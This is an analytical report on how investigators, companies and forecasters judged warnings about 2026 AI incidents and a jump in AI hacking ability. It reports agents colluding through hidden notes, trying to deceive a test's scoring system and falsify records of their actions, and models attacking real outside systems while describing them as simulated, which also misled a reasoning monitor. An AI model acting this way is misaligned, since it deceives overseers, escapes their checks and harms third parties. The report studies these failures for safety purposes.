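OpenAI let two staff members from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spend six days at its offices examining part of the incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files to the main message board, and that about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

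The investigators concentrated on what agents did between 7 and 13 July. The agreed scope excluded the events of May, the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI's investigation and planned remedies. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the text, though the investigators say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. METR's report is therefore good evidence about the agents but offers almost none about how staff judged the warnings, for which the main source is OpenAI itself.

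The public learned of the warnings in stages. OpenAI's statement of 21 July did not mention the warnings from May, June and early July. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* that the company's executives first spoke publicly on 5 August about the agents' months of cooperation. The record may still be incomplete, because Willison (2026) refers to an undisclosed attack in May by OpenAI's agents on RubyGems, a public library of software packages.

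Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, later listed five surprises and admitted to having fundamentally misunderstood the incident at first. Cotra knew that more than one model was involved, but assumed that a few agents had escaped separately or that one agent had started several helpers. Cotra took reports that agents were "leaving notes" as a garbled reference to something ordinary, such as the summaries that agents write to keep track of long tasks. Cotra also thought that the agents had attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to their test. In fact, they had already worked out how to produce the answers, and most were looking for information about the scoring system in order to deceive it.

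The other two surprises were that some agents risked failing their own tasks to help the group, and that agents had tried to falsify the records of their actions. The investigators discovered the falsification attempts only on their second-to-last day.

Cotra's assumptions all made the incident seem smaller or simpler than it was. The interpretation of "notes" looks like normalcy bias, since it treated an ambiguous sign as routine. But Cotra had little evidence at first, and the best-known earlier cases of cheating involved single agents. OpenAI's first statement had also described the models as seeking test solutions. Someone relying on that statement and on past experience could reasonably have reached the same view. The statement may also have anchored Cotra's judgment, but showing this would require comparing Cotra with people who saw the same evidence but hadn't read the statement.

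Cotra wrote this list after learning the facts, so it may not match her earlier beliefs exactly. But hindsight bias usually makes people think they expected what happened, so an admission of surprise is more believable than a claim of foresight.

Even with direct access to the evidence, the investigators took time to correct some mistakes. They saw the word "PHASEONE" throughout the agents' messages and assumed it meant a project stage until their third visit, when they learned that it referred to an agent. They also substantially expanded and revised their report as OpenAI supplied more data.

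People can also overestimate an incident's severity when they revise their first judgment. Cotra wrote that, compared with the reward hacking known six months earlier, the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. Nobody knows how to measure that distance, so this is one investigator's impression, and it depends partly on a forecast of what later models will do.

### Anthropic and the model's own explanation

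OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own evaluations. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff began the search on 23 July, stopped all cyber evaluations that day and had identified three incidents by 24 July. They notified the affected organizations on 27 July and published an account on 30 July.

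The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them with access. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public library, and 15 real systems installed it. The model's written reasoning repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated.

Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, blaming how people had set up the tests more than the models' own conduct. By 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it described both an operational failure and two alignment problems. On 9 September, it withdrew the July interpretation and acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said.

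Between July and September, researchers had tested the stated belief in several ways.

| Test of Claude Mythos 5 | Result |
|---|---|
| Read its reasoning during the incident | It clearly labelled incoming evidence as a sign of the real internet at 1% of its steps |
| Show the same evidence, piece by piece, to separate copies of the model | They judged 79% of it to come from real systems |
| Add evidence that the target was real, just before the model committed to its plan | The share of runs noting that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but about 45% still took actions outside the test environment |
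| State outright that the target was on the public internet | No run continued by the original route, though 22% looked for a simulated alternative |
| Ask whether its actions might cause real harm, and describe the answer as private | It acknowledged possible harm 27% of the time, compared with 13% otherwise |

The third test weakens the July interpretation the most. If the model had acted only because it thought the target was simulated, evidence that the target was real should have made it stop more often. That evidence changed what the model wrote but did not clearly change what it did. Only an unambiguous statement stopped it from using the original route.

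The model's statements that its environment was simulated were weak evidence of an honest mistake, because it might have written the same thing if it favoured any interpretation that let it continue. Suppose investigators think these two explanations are equally likely, and that the model would call the environment simulated 95% of the time if it was honestly mistaken and 90% of the time if it favoured interpretations that let it continue. Reading such a statement then raises the probability of an honest mistake to only about 51%.

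An admission in a model's reasoning can be much more informative than an excuse. Some of OpenAI's agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face might be outside the scope of their task. An agent in a harmless run would have little reason to write that, so it is strong evidence that the run was harmful. Investigators can therefore learn a lot from a model's reasoning without accepting every justification in it.

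These tests don't show that Claude Mythos 5 was lying. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest, and describes its conduct as biased reasoning combined with recklessness. The methods also have weaknesses, since the model's answers depended on how researchers phrased their questions, other AI models graded many of the results, and researchers could not perfectly recreate the original environment when they replayed parts of the incident.

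### Was the July judgment a mistake?

Anthropic says it was overconfident because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. A week is a short time to study how a model reasons, and the July account did say that the distinction between the two kinds of failure was not sharp. The configuration error was also real, and Anthropic still believes the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended.

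But Anthropic already had some of the contrary evidence by 30 July. It knew that another model, Claude Opus 4.7, had recognized in all four of its runs that its target was real, and that recognizing this had not made it stop. It also knew that Claude Mythos 5 had written, before publishing the malicious software, that doing so on the real internet would be "NOT okay". Anthropic reported both facts but gave them less weight than it did later. It seems to have under-updated, though no one can calculate the correct belief for a case like this.

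Anthropic's interests could also explain the July judgment. A configuration error is easier to fix, and less damaging to a company's reputation, than a fault in the product it sells. Anthropic later withdrew the judgment, which counts against this explanation, but not decisively, because the company was already discussing an independent review with METR in July and could expect outsiders to examine a favourable interpretation. In September METR signed an agreement to investigate all the known incidents, with access to Anthropic's staff, for an initial eight weeks with an option to extend.

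The incident was judged first an operational failure, then a mixed one, then serious misalignment. Anchoring on the first category could have slowed this change, but a careful investigator might have moved through the same steps, because new experiments arrived between the first judgment and the last. Anthropic reversed its original view within six weeks, so its public statement did not commit it to that view for long, although Weick's account of Bhopal might suggest it would.

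### When a monitor accepts the same explanation

Monitoring software can make the same mistake as a human investigator. Anthropic tested several new monitors on the transcripts of the three incidents it had studied in depth. One type checks a model's reasoning after a run for sabotage or extreme recklessness. According to Anthropic, it would have caught two of the incidents but missed the Claude Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated and the harm as unreal.

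A person and a monitor that both read the model's reasoning are therefore not independent checks, because both may accept a persuasive but false explanation in it. A monitor that judges the actions themselves is less likely to be misled this way. Anthropic found that another new type of monitor, which blocks dangerous actions before the model can carry them out, reliably caught the behaviour in these incidents.

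### The incident that the first search missed

Anthropic's July search covered 141,006 evaluation runs in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. It found six harmful runs, or about one in 23,500. In four of the six, Claude had attacked the same organization. Someone who opened one of the 141,006 transcripts at random and assumed it was harmless would almost certainly have been right.

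But the search relied on an AI agent and overlooked a separate batch of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff found the batch in August while assembling material for METR. It contained a fourth incident, which SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* also reported. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into a third party's system in January, although in July Anthropic had dated the earliest incidents to April.

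The earlier lack of alarms had also been weak evidence of safety, because Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the runs had finished. It could not rely on victims to report intrusions either. By 30 July it had reached two of the three organizations in the original incidents, and neither had noticed.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. Finding the known incidents is a useful check on the search, but four is a small number. A search with only an even chance of detecting each incident would still find all four one time in 16. Anthropic also knew about these four when it designed the search, which may have made them easier to find than unfamiliar ones.

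OpenAI also had to correct an early assurance. By 23 July it had received reports that all work with the family of models behind the break-in had stopped. Staff later found another version still in use and shut it down on 29 July.

Anthropic's records also contain direct evidence of people dismissing warnings, although these concerned training rather than the four incidents. Its automated monitors flagged tasks that models could cheat on or could not complete properly. According to Anthropic, human reviewers sometimes wrongly dismissed these flags as false positives, so faulty tasks stayed in use longer. By spring 2026, such faults were appearing faster than staff could filter or fix them. Workload is therefore a plausible cause of the dismissals, as is alarm fatigue. Separating the two would require data on whether reviewers dismissed more real problems after a run of false alarms, even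 when they were no busier.

### One hour or three days at the UK institute

The UK institute may have recognized its incident quickly. On the morning of 28 July, its security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a testing system. Within minutes, staff began reviewing the agent's activity, and they found a malicious code change the agent had proposed to a real software project. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, they ended all evaluation runs and isolated the relevant machines within one hour of the alert.

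However, the hour is counted from the alert, not from the first harmful action. The agents' unauthorized activity took place between 25 and 28 July, so some of it went unnoticed for up to three days. The general security system that caught it was not designed to monitor evaluations as they ran. AISI eventually found 19 unauthorized actions in 10 of 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

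AISI's quick response doesn't prove that it was better than OpenAI at recognizing emergencies. AISI's staff soon found an attack on an outside project, whereas the activity that OpenAI's responders traced on 27 June was inside the company's own network. AISI's staff could also have read OpenAI's announcement a week earlier, which made it much easier to imagine that an agent in a test might attack outsiders. OpenAI acted quickly on the alert of 19 July, which suggests that clearer evidence and better timing explain at least part of the difference.

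AISI was also more cautious than Anthropic about what the agent believed. In its report, published five days after Anthropic's first account, AISI called the evidence mixed and left open when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. AISI didn't need to settle that question before stopping the runs, because the target was real whatever the agent believed.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, which helped create the danger. It had considered this risk acceptable with earlier generations of models, and it acknowledges that it did not revisit the decision quickly enough as capabilities advanced. That fits under-updating, but the report does not show whether staff noticed the improvement and underestimated its importance or simply had no procedure for reviewing the decision. A risk assessment that isn't updated as models change can become too low even if nobody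 misreads an alert.

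## Judging a sudden jump in AI capability

AISI accepted the risk of giving agents internet access when models were weaker. Whether accepting it still made sense in July 2026 depended on how much the models had improved, and someone had to judge this before any agent did damage. A capability jump is an improvement larger or faster than the recent trend suggested, and it may cause no harm for months, or ever. The evidence for a jump is mostly test scores and demonstrations, and much of it comes from the company that built the model, which has an interest in whether people believe there was a jump.

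Tests also tend to become uninformative just when a jump occurs. If a model solves every task, its score can't show how much better it is than its predecessor. Some measures of AI progress also grow exponentially, and people are bad at projecting exponential growth.

### Exponential growth bias

Suppose the longest task an AI model can complete takes a person one hour, and this length doubles every four months. It will reach two hours after four months, four after eight and eight after a year. Someone who sees the first one-hour gain and expects the same gain every four months will predict only four hours after a year. For two years, they will predict seven hours instead of 64.

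Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria measured this tendency, called exponential growth bias, in 1975. In one task, they showed people a pollution index for five successive years (3, 7, 20, 55 and 148) and asked them to estimate by intuition what it would be five years later. The index grows about 2.7-fold each year, so the answer is roughly 22,000. In such tasks, it was not unusual for two-thirds of participants to give less than a tenth of the correct value.

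A follow-up from 1978, *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, describes these answers with a simple model. If a series really grows by a factor of e^b at each step, people continue it as if the factor were

α × e^(βb)

with α equal to 1 or slightly more and β typically below 0.2. Someone with α = 1 and β = 0.2 treats yearly growth of 2.7-fold as about 1.2-fold, and expects the index to reach about 400. As the title indicates, seeing a longer stretch of the series did not help.

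The size of the error depends on how people hear about the growth. *Intuition and exponential growth* (2021) reports how many cases of a disease people expected after 30 days, starting from 974.

| What people heard | Correct answer | Median answer | Share biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases grow 9% a day | 12,923 | 5,000 | 65% |
| Cases double every 8 days | 13,105 | 15,000 | 41% |
| Cases grow 26% a day | 999,253 | 15,000 | 90% |
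| Cases double every 3 days | 997,376 | 256,000 | 67% |

The bias was worse for faster growth. People who were given a doubling time did better, and their median answer for the slower disease was slightly too high.

Participants in these experiments were told how fast the quantity was growing, or saw a series with an obvious pattern. People forecasting AI progress can't know whether the doubling will continue. A forecaster who expects it to slow will give a lower figure than the recent trend implies, and may be right to do so.

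### What Anthropic claimed, and what AISI measured

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* that it would not release a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public. It said AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old. Anthropic gave 11 partner organizations and more than 40 others access to the model so they could repair their software first, and committed up to $100 million worth of free use.

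AISI tested the model independently. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also tested the model on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, doing so in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

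AISI's simulated network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off a security alert. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compared succeeding against such weak defences to scoring against the world's worst goalkeeper, according to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*.

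### The sceptics' case

Few of the sceptics thought the model was useless. Martin called it "a big deal" but unlikely to be the end of the world. Peter Swire, a cybersecurity professor, said many colleagues considered it "pretty much what was expected". Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, admitted he knew little about the unreleased model but bet that it was "probably not as bad as they say" (*What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*).

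The security researcher Bruce Schneier objected mainly to missing evidence. In the essay *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, he and David Lie wrote that the size of the advance was unclear and complained that Anthropic had shown a "highlight reel". Security contractors had agreed with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 cases, but Anthropic had not said how often the model reported flaws that did not exist. A tool that reports every real flaw along with thousands of false ones still needs many skilled people to check its work.

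In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport pointed out that Anthropic had already credited Claude Opus 4.6 with finding more than 500 previously unknown flaws. On CyberGym, a test that uses known flaws, the score had risen from 66.6% to 83.1%, which Newport considered solid incremental progress. He suggested that Mythos might be little more than Opus 4.6 tuned for a handful of tests, and advised readers to discount AI companies' claims almost entirely until someone independently verified them.

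Both essays relied on an experiment by the security company Aisle, in which small public models recognized several of the flaws that Anthropic had publicized. A reader who commented on Newport's article quoted Aisle's caveat that it had given the models the faulty piece of code directly, often with a hint, whereas a real search starts from a whole program. The reader also noticed that Newport had counted this evidence twice, by listing the head of Hugging Face and an Aisle researcher as two sources when both were describing the same experiment.

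### What later evidence supported

On 11 June 2026, the research organization Epoch AI published *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, which combined about 15 hacking tests into one index. Most measured exploit development, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. On that skill, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

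Epoch AI's work also explains why informed people had disagreed. Some had compared GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview, which was about as good as GPT-5.5, rather than the stronger version that partners received in April. Others had relied on tests that both models had nearly maxed out, such as CyberGym. The gain Newport cited on that test looks modest in points, but it means the failure rate halved, from 33.4% to 16.9%. Epoch AI later used a higher score of 74% for Opus 4.6, which makes the gain smaller. But it considered the test essentially saturated, so the score can't settle the argument either way.

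The evidence supported the sceptics more on finding flaws than on exploiting them. Epoch AI could not tell how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws, because its partners had also begun spending far more on the search. In curl, a heavily audited library that other AI tools had already scanned, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than earlier tools. However, several users' reports favoured the model on Schneier's question about false alarms. Its skill at building attacks helped it check whether a suspected flaw was real.

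Anthropic was partly responsible for the confusion. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote on 22 May that the company's main concern had been the model's ability to build complete attacks. The April announcement mentioned this ability but led with the thousands of flaws the model had found. Critics who replied that other models could also find flaws were addressing the most prominent claim rather than the strongest reason for withholding the model.

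AISI revised its own estimates twice. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, tracks the length of hacking tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, which would make it 2.8 times as long after a year. By February 2026, it estimated a doubling every 4.7 months, or almost a sixfold increase in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI didn't know whether they were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend, partly because Mythos Preview had completed all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt. The stronger version of Mythos Preview that partners had received also completed a second simulated attack, which the version AISI first tested had failed.

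Schneier and Newport wrote their essays in the first weeks, so the essays don't show how either writer responded to this evidence. Schneier would not need to change his view much, because he had left open how large the advance was. Newport's suggestion that the model was merely tuned for a few tests is hard to reconcile with gains on so many tests, including AISI's simulated attacks.

### Forecasts of AI progress

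Numerical forecasts are easier to score than essays written after an announcement. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that both subject experts and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, had underestimated progress on the AI benchmarks MATH, MMLU and QuALITY.

The institute's regular panel made a similar error that winter. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed in December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so 33% meant solving five. Each problem was worth almost seven points, so a single score is only a rough measure of skill.

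In the spring of 2026 the panel forecast METR's time horizon, which is the time a human expert needs for software tasks that a model can complete with 80% success. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives a starting figure of 1.5 hours on 20 April. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview.

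Two kinds of reasoning could explain these low forecasts. AISI calculated that the METR figure had been doubling every 4.2 months since late 2024. At that rate, it would have doubled twice more in the 8.4 months left in the year, reaching 6 hours. A forecaster who instead added the last doubling's gain of 0.75 hours twice would have answered 3 hours, as the median member of the public did. That would be an error about growth. But a forecaster who expected a return to METR's older estimate, a doubling about every seven months, would have answered 3.4 or 3.5 hours, like the experts and superforecasters. That would be a defensible bet on a slower trend. The medians don't show which kind of reasoning the panel used.

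Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, admits to both kinds of error in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), an October review of 18 months of predictions. Unsure whether the faster trend after 2024 would last, Todd often predicted something between it and the earlier trend. Todd also failed to appreciate that under steady proportional growth, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

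Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The largest error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve something like a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents solved one, the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow, with a computer-checked proof.

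A different group of forecasters came much closer. Epoch AI scored the predictions that 421 people made for the end of 2025 in a survey by the AI Digest, a website about AI progress.

| Measure | Starting value in the survey | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems; 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
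| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The median forecasts were almost exact for two of the five benchmarks, too low for two and too high for one. They were far too low for revenue and too high for public concern. These forecasters were unusual in that half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. People who always expect fast progress will look well calibrated in a year when progress is fast.

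Some forecasters even expected more progress than occurred. In 2025 a group of researchers published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very rapid progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised that figure to about 75%.

### Do the revisions show under-updating?

By the test described earlier, revisions should average out to zero if forecasters use all their evidence. But the panel's average rating of the impact it expected AI to have by 2040 rose between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. The scale has ten levels, with electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. About three-quarters of the members changed their rating by no more than one level.

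That is weak evidence of under-updating. The 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times had all seen the same nine months of news, so their revisions are closer to one observation than to 264. If those months were surprising, a perfect forecaster would have revised upward too. The same caution applies to Todd's scores, because mathematics, programming and revenue may all have beaten expectations for a single reason, that the faster trend unexpectedly continued.

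The repeated misses are more suggestive. The institute's 2025 finding gave forecasters a reason to raise their estimates of benchmark scores, yet the panel's median was too low in December and probably again in April. A forecaster who knew of each miss could have predicted the direction of the next. But two or three misses in one period of rapid progress can't show a lasting habit, and the AI Digest's forecasters didn't show the same pattern. A stronger test would follow the same people across many measures, including those on which progress was slower than expected. Todd reports correcting both errors by the end of 2025 and forecasting more accurately since.

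The philosopher Joe Carlsmith applied the same rule to people's expectations about themselves in a 2023 essay, *Predictable updating about AI risk*. Carlsmith observed that people may accept in the abstract that AI will become very powerful, but take the danger seriously only after seeing an impressive system. If they can foresee that reaction, and think it will be justified, they should adopt part of the belief now. The minimum is

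belief now ≥ chance of seeing the evidence × belief after seeing it

Suppose a bank's security chief thinks there is a 60% chance that next year's models will break into a well-defended test network. If they do, the chief would put the chance of a serious attack on the bank at 30%. Today's estimate of that chance should therefore be at least 0.6 × 0.3, or 18%. If the chief says 5%, at least one of the three numbers is wrong.

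The argument applies only if the later reaction can be trusted. Someone who expects to panic at a vivid demonstration has no reason to panic in advance. People can also reasonably expect that their next revision will probably be upward. A forecaster may expect a small rise with 80% probability and a fall four times as large with 20%, and those cancel out. The error is to expect a rise on average and wait for it instead of revising now.

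### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

An organization's public statement can also sound more reassuring than the judgment behind it. In August 2026, Anthropic published a risk report that discussed how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic described the speed-up in the public version as significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, in which Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

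In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models had been low. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. The public wording gave readers little sign that Anthropic's estimate was so close to two.

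Filtering explains this case better than anchoring or exponential growth bias, because the private estimate was less reassuring than the public wording. Similarly, WHO published a "moderate" risk rating for the new coronavirus, and readers could not tell that its staff had assessed the risk as higher. Anyone who relied on Anthropic's public report could reasonably believe that the acceleration was clearly below two.

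Anthropic's wording was not false. The company thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, so "less than two" may have been its honest best guess. But at this level of precision, a factor of 1.97 is indistinguishable from a factor of 2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarizes METR's own estimate for October as capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times.

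Outsiders can't fully check METR's conclusion either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, thought the acceleration had already been obvious, but noted that the report had led many people to expect faster progress. Some of them may have been slow to believe public evidence, while others had only now learned what someone who had seen the private evidence concluded.

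### Which mechanisms are likely, and how to detect them

Forecasters can easily anchor on the last published score when predicting the next one. The AI Digest survey offers weak evidence of this. Its starting figure for revenue, $4.7 billion, was months out of date, and the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast assumed 3.4-fold growth, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting figure. The outdated figure can therefore account for roughly 40% of the forecast's shortfall. But using a figure that the organizers supplied is not anchoring bias if forecasters believed it was current.

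The same survey could also help test whether reference scores influence forecasts. Its organizers updated some of these scores several weeks after it opened, raising the one for SWE-bench Verified from 55% to 71.7%. If earlier respondents gave lower forecasts than later ones who knew the same news, the reference score influenced them. A cleaner experiment would show forecasters the same full history of scores and vary only which score they consider first.

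"It's just hype" is the ordinary explanation for an alarming announcement, much as "a truck backfiring" is for a distant explosion, and it is often correct. Suppose an assessor gives a 20% chance that a jump is real, and thinks a company would make a dramatic claim 90% of the time if it were real and 60% of the time if it weren't. The claim should raise the estimate only to 27%. But if an independent test then gives a result that is ten times as likely if the jump is real as if it isn't, the estimate should rise to 79%. Discounting the company's claim is reasonable, but discounting the independent test equally would be a sign of normalcy bias. By Newport's rule, AISI's results deserved much more weight than Anthropic's.

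Some people also took the lack of visible effects as evidence against the jump. On 17 April, ten days after the announcement, a reader of Schneier's blog wrote that there had been no flood of repaired flaws and so no evidence for Anthropic's claims. Such a flood was unlikely to be visible yet, because companies usually keep a flaw secret until they have fixed it, and Scientific American reported that 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unrepaired. Epoch AI later counted the serious flaws recorded by 21 major organizations and found 142% more in April, and 262% more in May, than the 2025 level. Spending on searches had also increased, so this rise doesn't prove a jump in skill, but the lack of a visible rise in mid-April was even weaker evidence against one.

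The lack of a disastrous attack was also weak evidence while only about 50 organizations, chosen to defend software, could use Mythos Preview. It would have become stronger evidence once criminals had access to an equally capable model. To test whether people give the lack of an attack too much weight, a researcher could ask them how likely a visible attack would have been by that date if the claims were true, and compare their answers with their confidence that the claims were false.

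### Reacting too strongly

Going by the experiments on weak and strong signs, we should expect people to overreact to a few striking examples. A company that searches thousands of programs and publicizes three flaws has chosen the three most impressive, so they are weak evidence of typical performance. Some newspapers did treat Mythos Preview as a looming disaster in April. OpenAI had also temporarily withheld GPT-2 as too dangerous in 2019, and that model now looks primitive.

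Others besides companies have a motive to exaggerate. Swire observed that corporate security chiefs and security vendors have good reason to stress the worst case, even when they privately expect much less harm. Martin added that organizations rarely lose money by predicting disaster. An assessor who corrects only for complacency will therefore sometimes repeat other people's exaggerations.

A record-breaking model can also make a trend look faster than it is. Analysts pay most attention to whichever model has just exceeded expectations, and part of its lead may come from luck or the choice of tests. AISI was right to leave open whether Mythos Preview had started a new trend. Forecasters who respond to past underestimates by raising every forecast could overshoot if progress slows. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect growth in computing power and research staff to slow, which would slow progress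 unless AI's contribution to research makes up for it.

Overreaction also does harm, because withholding a model from the public keeps it from many people who could use it for defence. Schneier and Lie worried that about 50 organizations could not replace the expertise of specialists in medical devices or industrial control systems, and that the software in those devices and systems might go unchecked.

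How much this matters depends on the response. In April AISI advised organizations to install security updates promptly, control access and keep good logs. These measures have few downsides and also protect against human attackers, so even someone who thought the jump was probably hype had reason to take them. Withholding a model from most of its potential users has far greater downsides, and the case for it depended heavily on whether Anthropic was right about exploit development.

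## Which countermeasures have been tested, and against which mechanism

Updates and logs protect an organization even when its staff misjudge a threat. Other countermeasures are meant to correct the judgment or make the response depend less on it. Experimenters have tested some of these, mostly on people judging prices, plans or invented cases. Much of the evidence on changes to whole organizations comes from the organizations that made them.

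### Arguing against the first figure

The best-supported defence against an anchor is to look for reasons it may be wrong. In 2000 Thomas Mussweiler, Fritz Strack and Tim Pfeiffer showed 60 German car experts a ten-year-old car and suggested a price, either too low or too high. The experts' valuations were about 1,000 marks higher after the high price than after the low one. When the experimenter also asked for arguments against the suggested price, the gap shrank to about 350 marks. The experiment was small and did not involve decisions about safety.

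The technique can do harm if people use it only on low estimates. Most alerts are minor, so staff who argue against every "minor" rating and never against a "serious" one will raise more false alarms.

Warning people about anchors has much weaker support. Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich reported in 2005 and 2006 that a warning made people move further from anchors they had supplied themselves. FORRT's *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* lists two attempts to repeat this work. In 2021, Kroworsch and colleagues found evidence against any effect of the warning. FORRT classes the other attempt, by Röseler and colleagues in 2024, as mixed, because anchoring appeared reliably but the factors that were supposed to change it did not reliably do so.

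Training may work better than a warning. Anne-Laure Sellier and colleagues (2019) gave 290 graduate students one session of training against confirmation bias, either before or after an unannounced business case modelled on the Challenger launch. Students trained before the case were 29% less likely to choose the option equivalent to launching. Who trained first depended on the course timetable, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

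### Estimates made before anyone shares one

An assessor who hears a colleague say "minor" before forming a view has acquired an anchor. Asking everyone to write down an estimate first avoids this, and it also makes the average more accurate. If n people make equally reliable estimates, each with error variance v, and the correlation between any two people's errors is r, then

error variance of the average = v × (r + (1 − r)/n)

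If five assessors judge independently, their errors are uncorrelated (r = 0), and averaging their estimates cuts the variance to a fifth and the typical error to 45% of one person's. If they influence each other enough to raise r to 0.6, the typical error is 82% of one person's, so the meeting gains little from the other four.

Jan Lorenz and colleagues (2011) had 144 students in Zurich answer factual questions several times. Students who saw other people's answers gave more similar answers and grew more confident, without the group becoming more accurate. But Joshua Becker and colleagues (2017) found that group averages became more accurate when people exchanged estimates in a network without a central figure, because the more accurate people revised their answers less.

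Neither experiment involved an emergency. Writing estimates separately also can't remove an anchor that everyone has already seen, such as the nurse's note in the study of heart failure patients.

### Telling people what to do, and who must do it

A warning that explains the danger and what to do about it reduces normalcy bias and the search for confirmation. Guylène Proulx and Jonathan Sime ran five evacuation drills at an underground station in Newcastle, England, and published the results in 1991. When passengers heard only an alarm bell, they took eight or nine minutes to start leaving. In the drill with the fullest announcements, which told people what was happening and where to go, they started within about a minute and a half. Each method was tested in only one drill, but the difference was large and the drills involved real passengers.

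We can't tell from the drills whether the announcements changed what people believed or only saved them from having to find out what to do, though people on a platform benefit equally either way.

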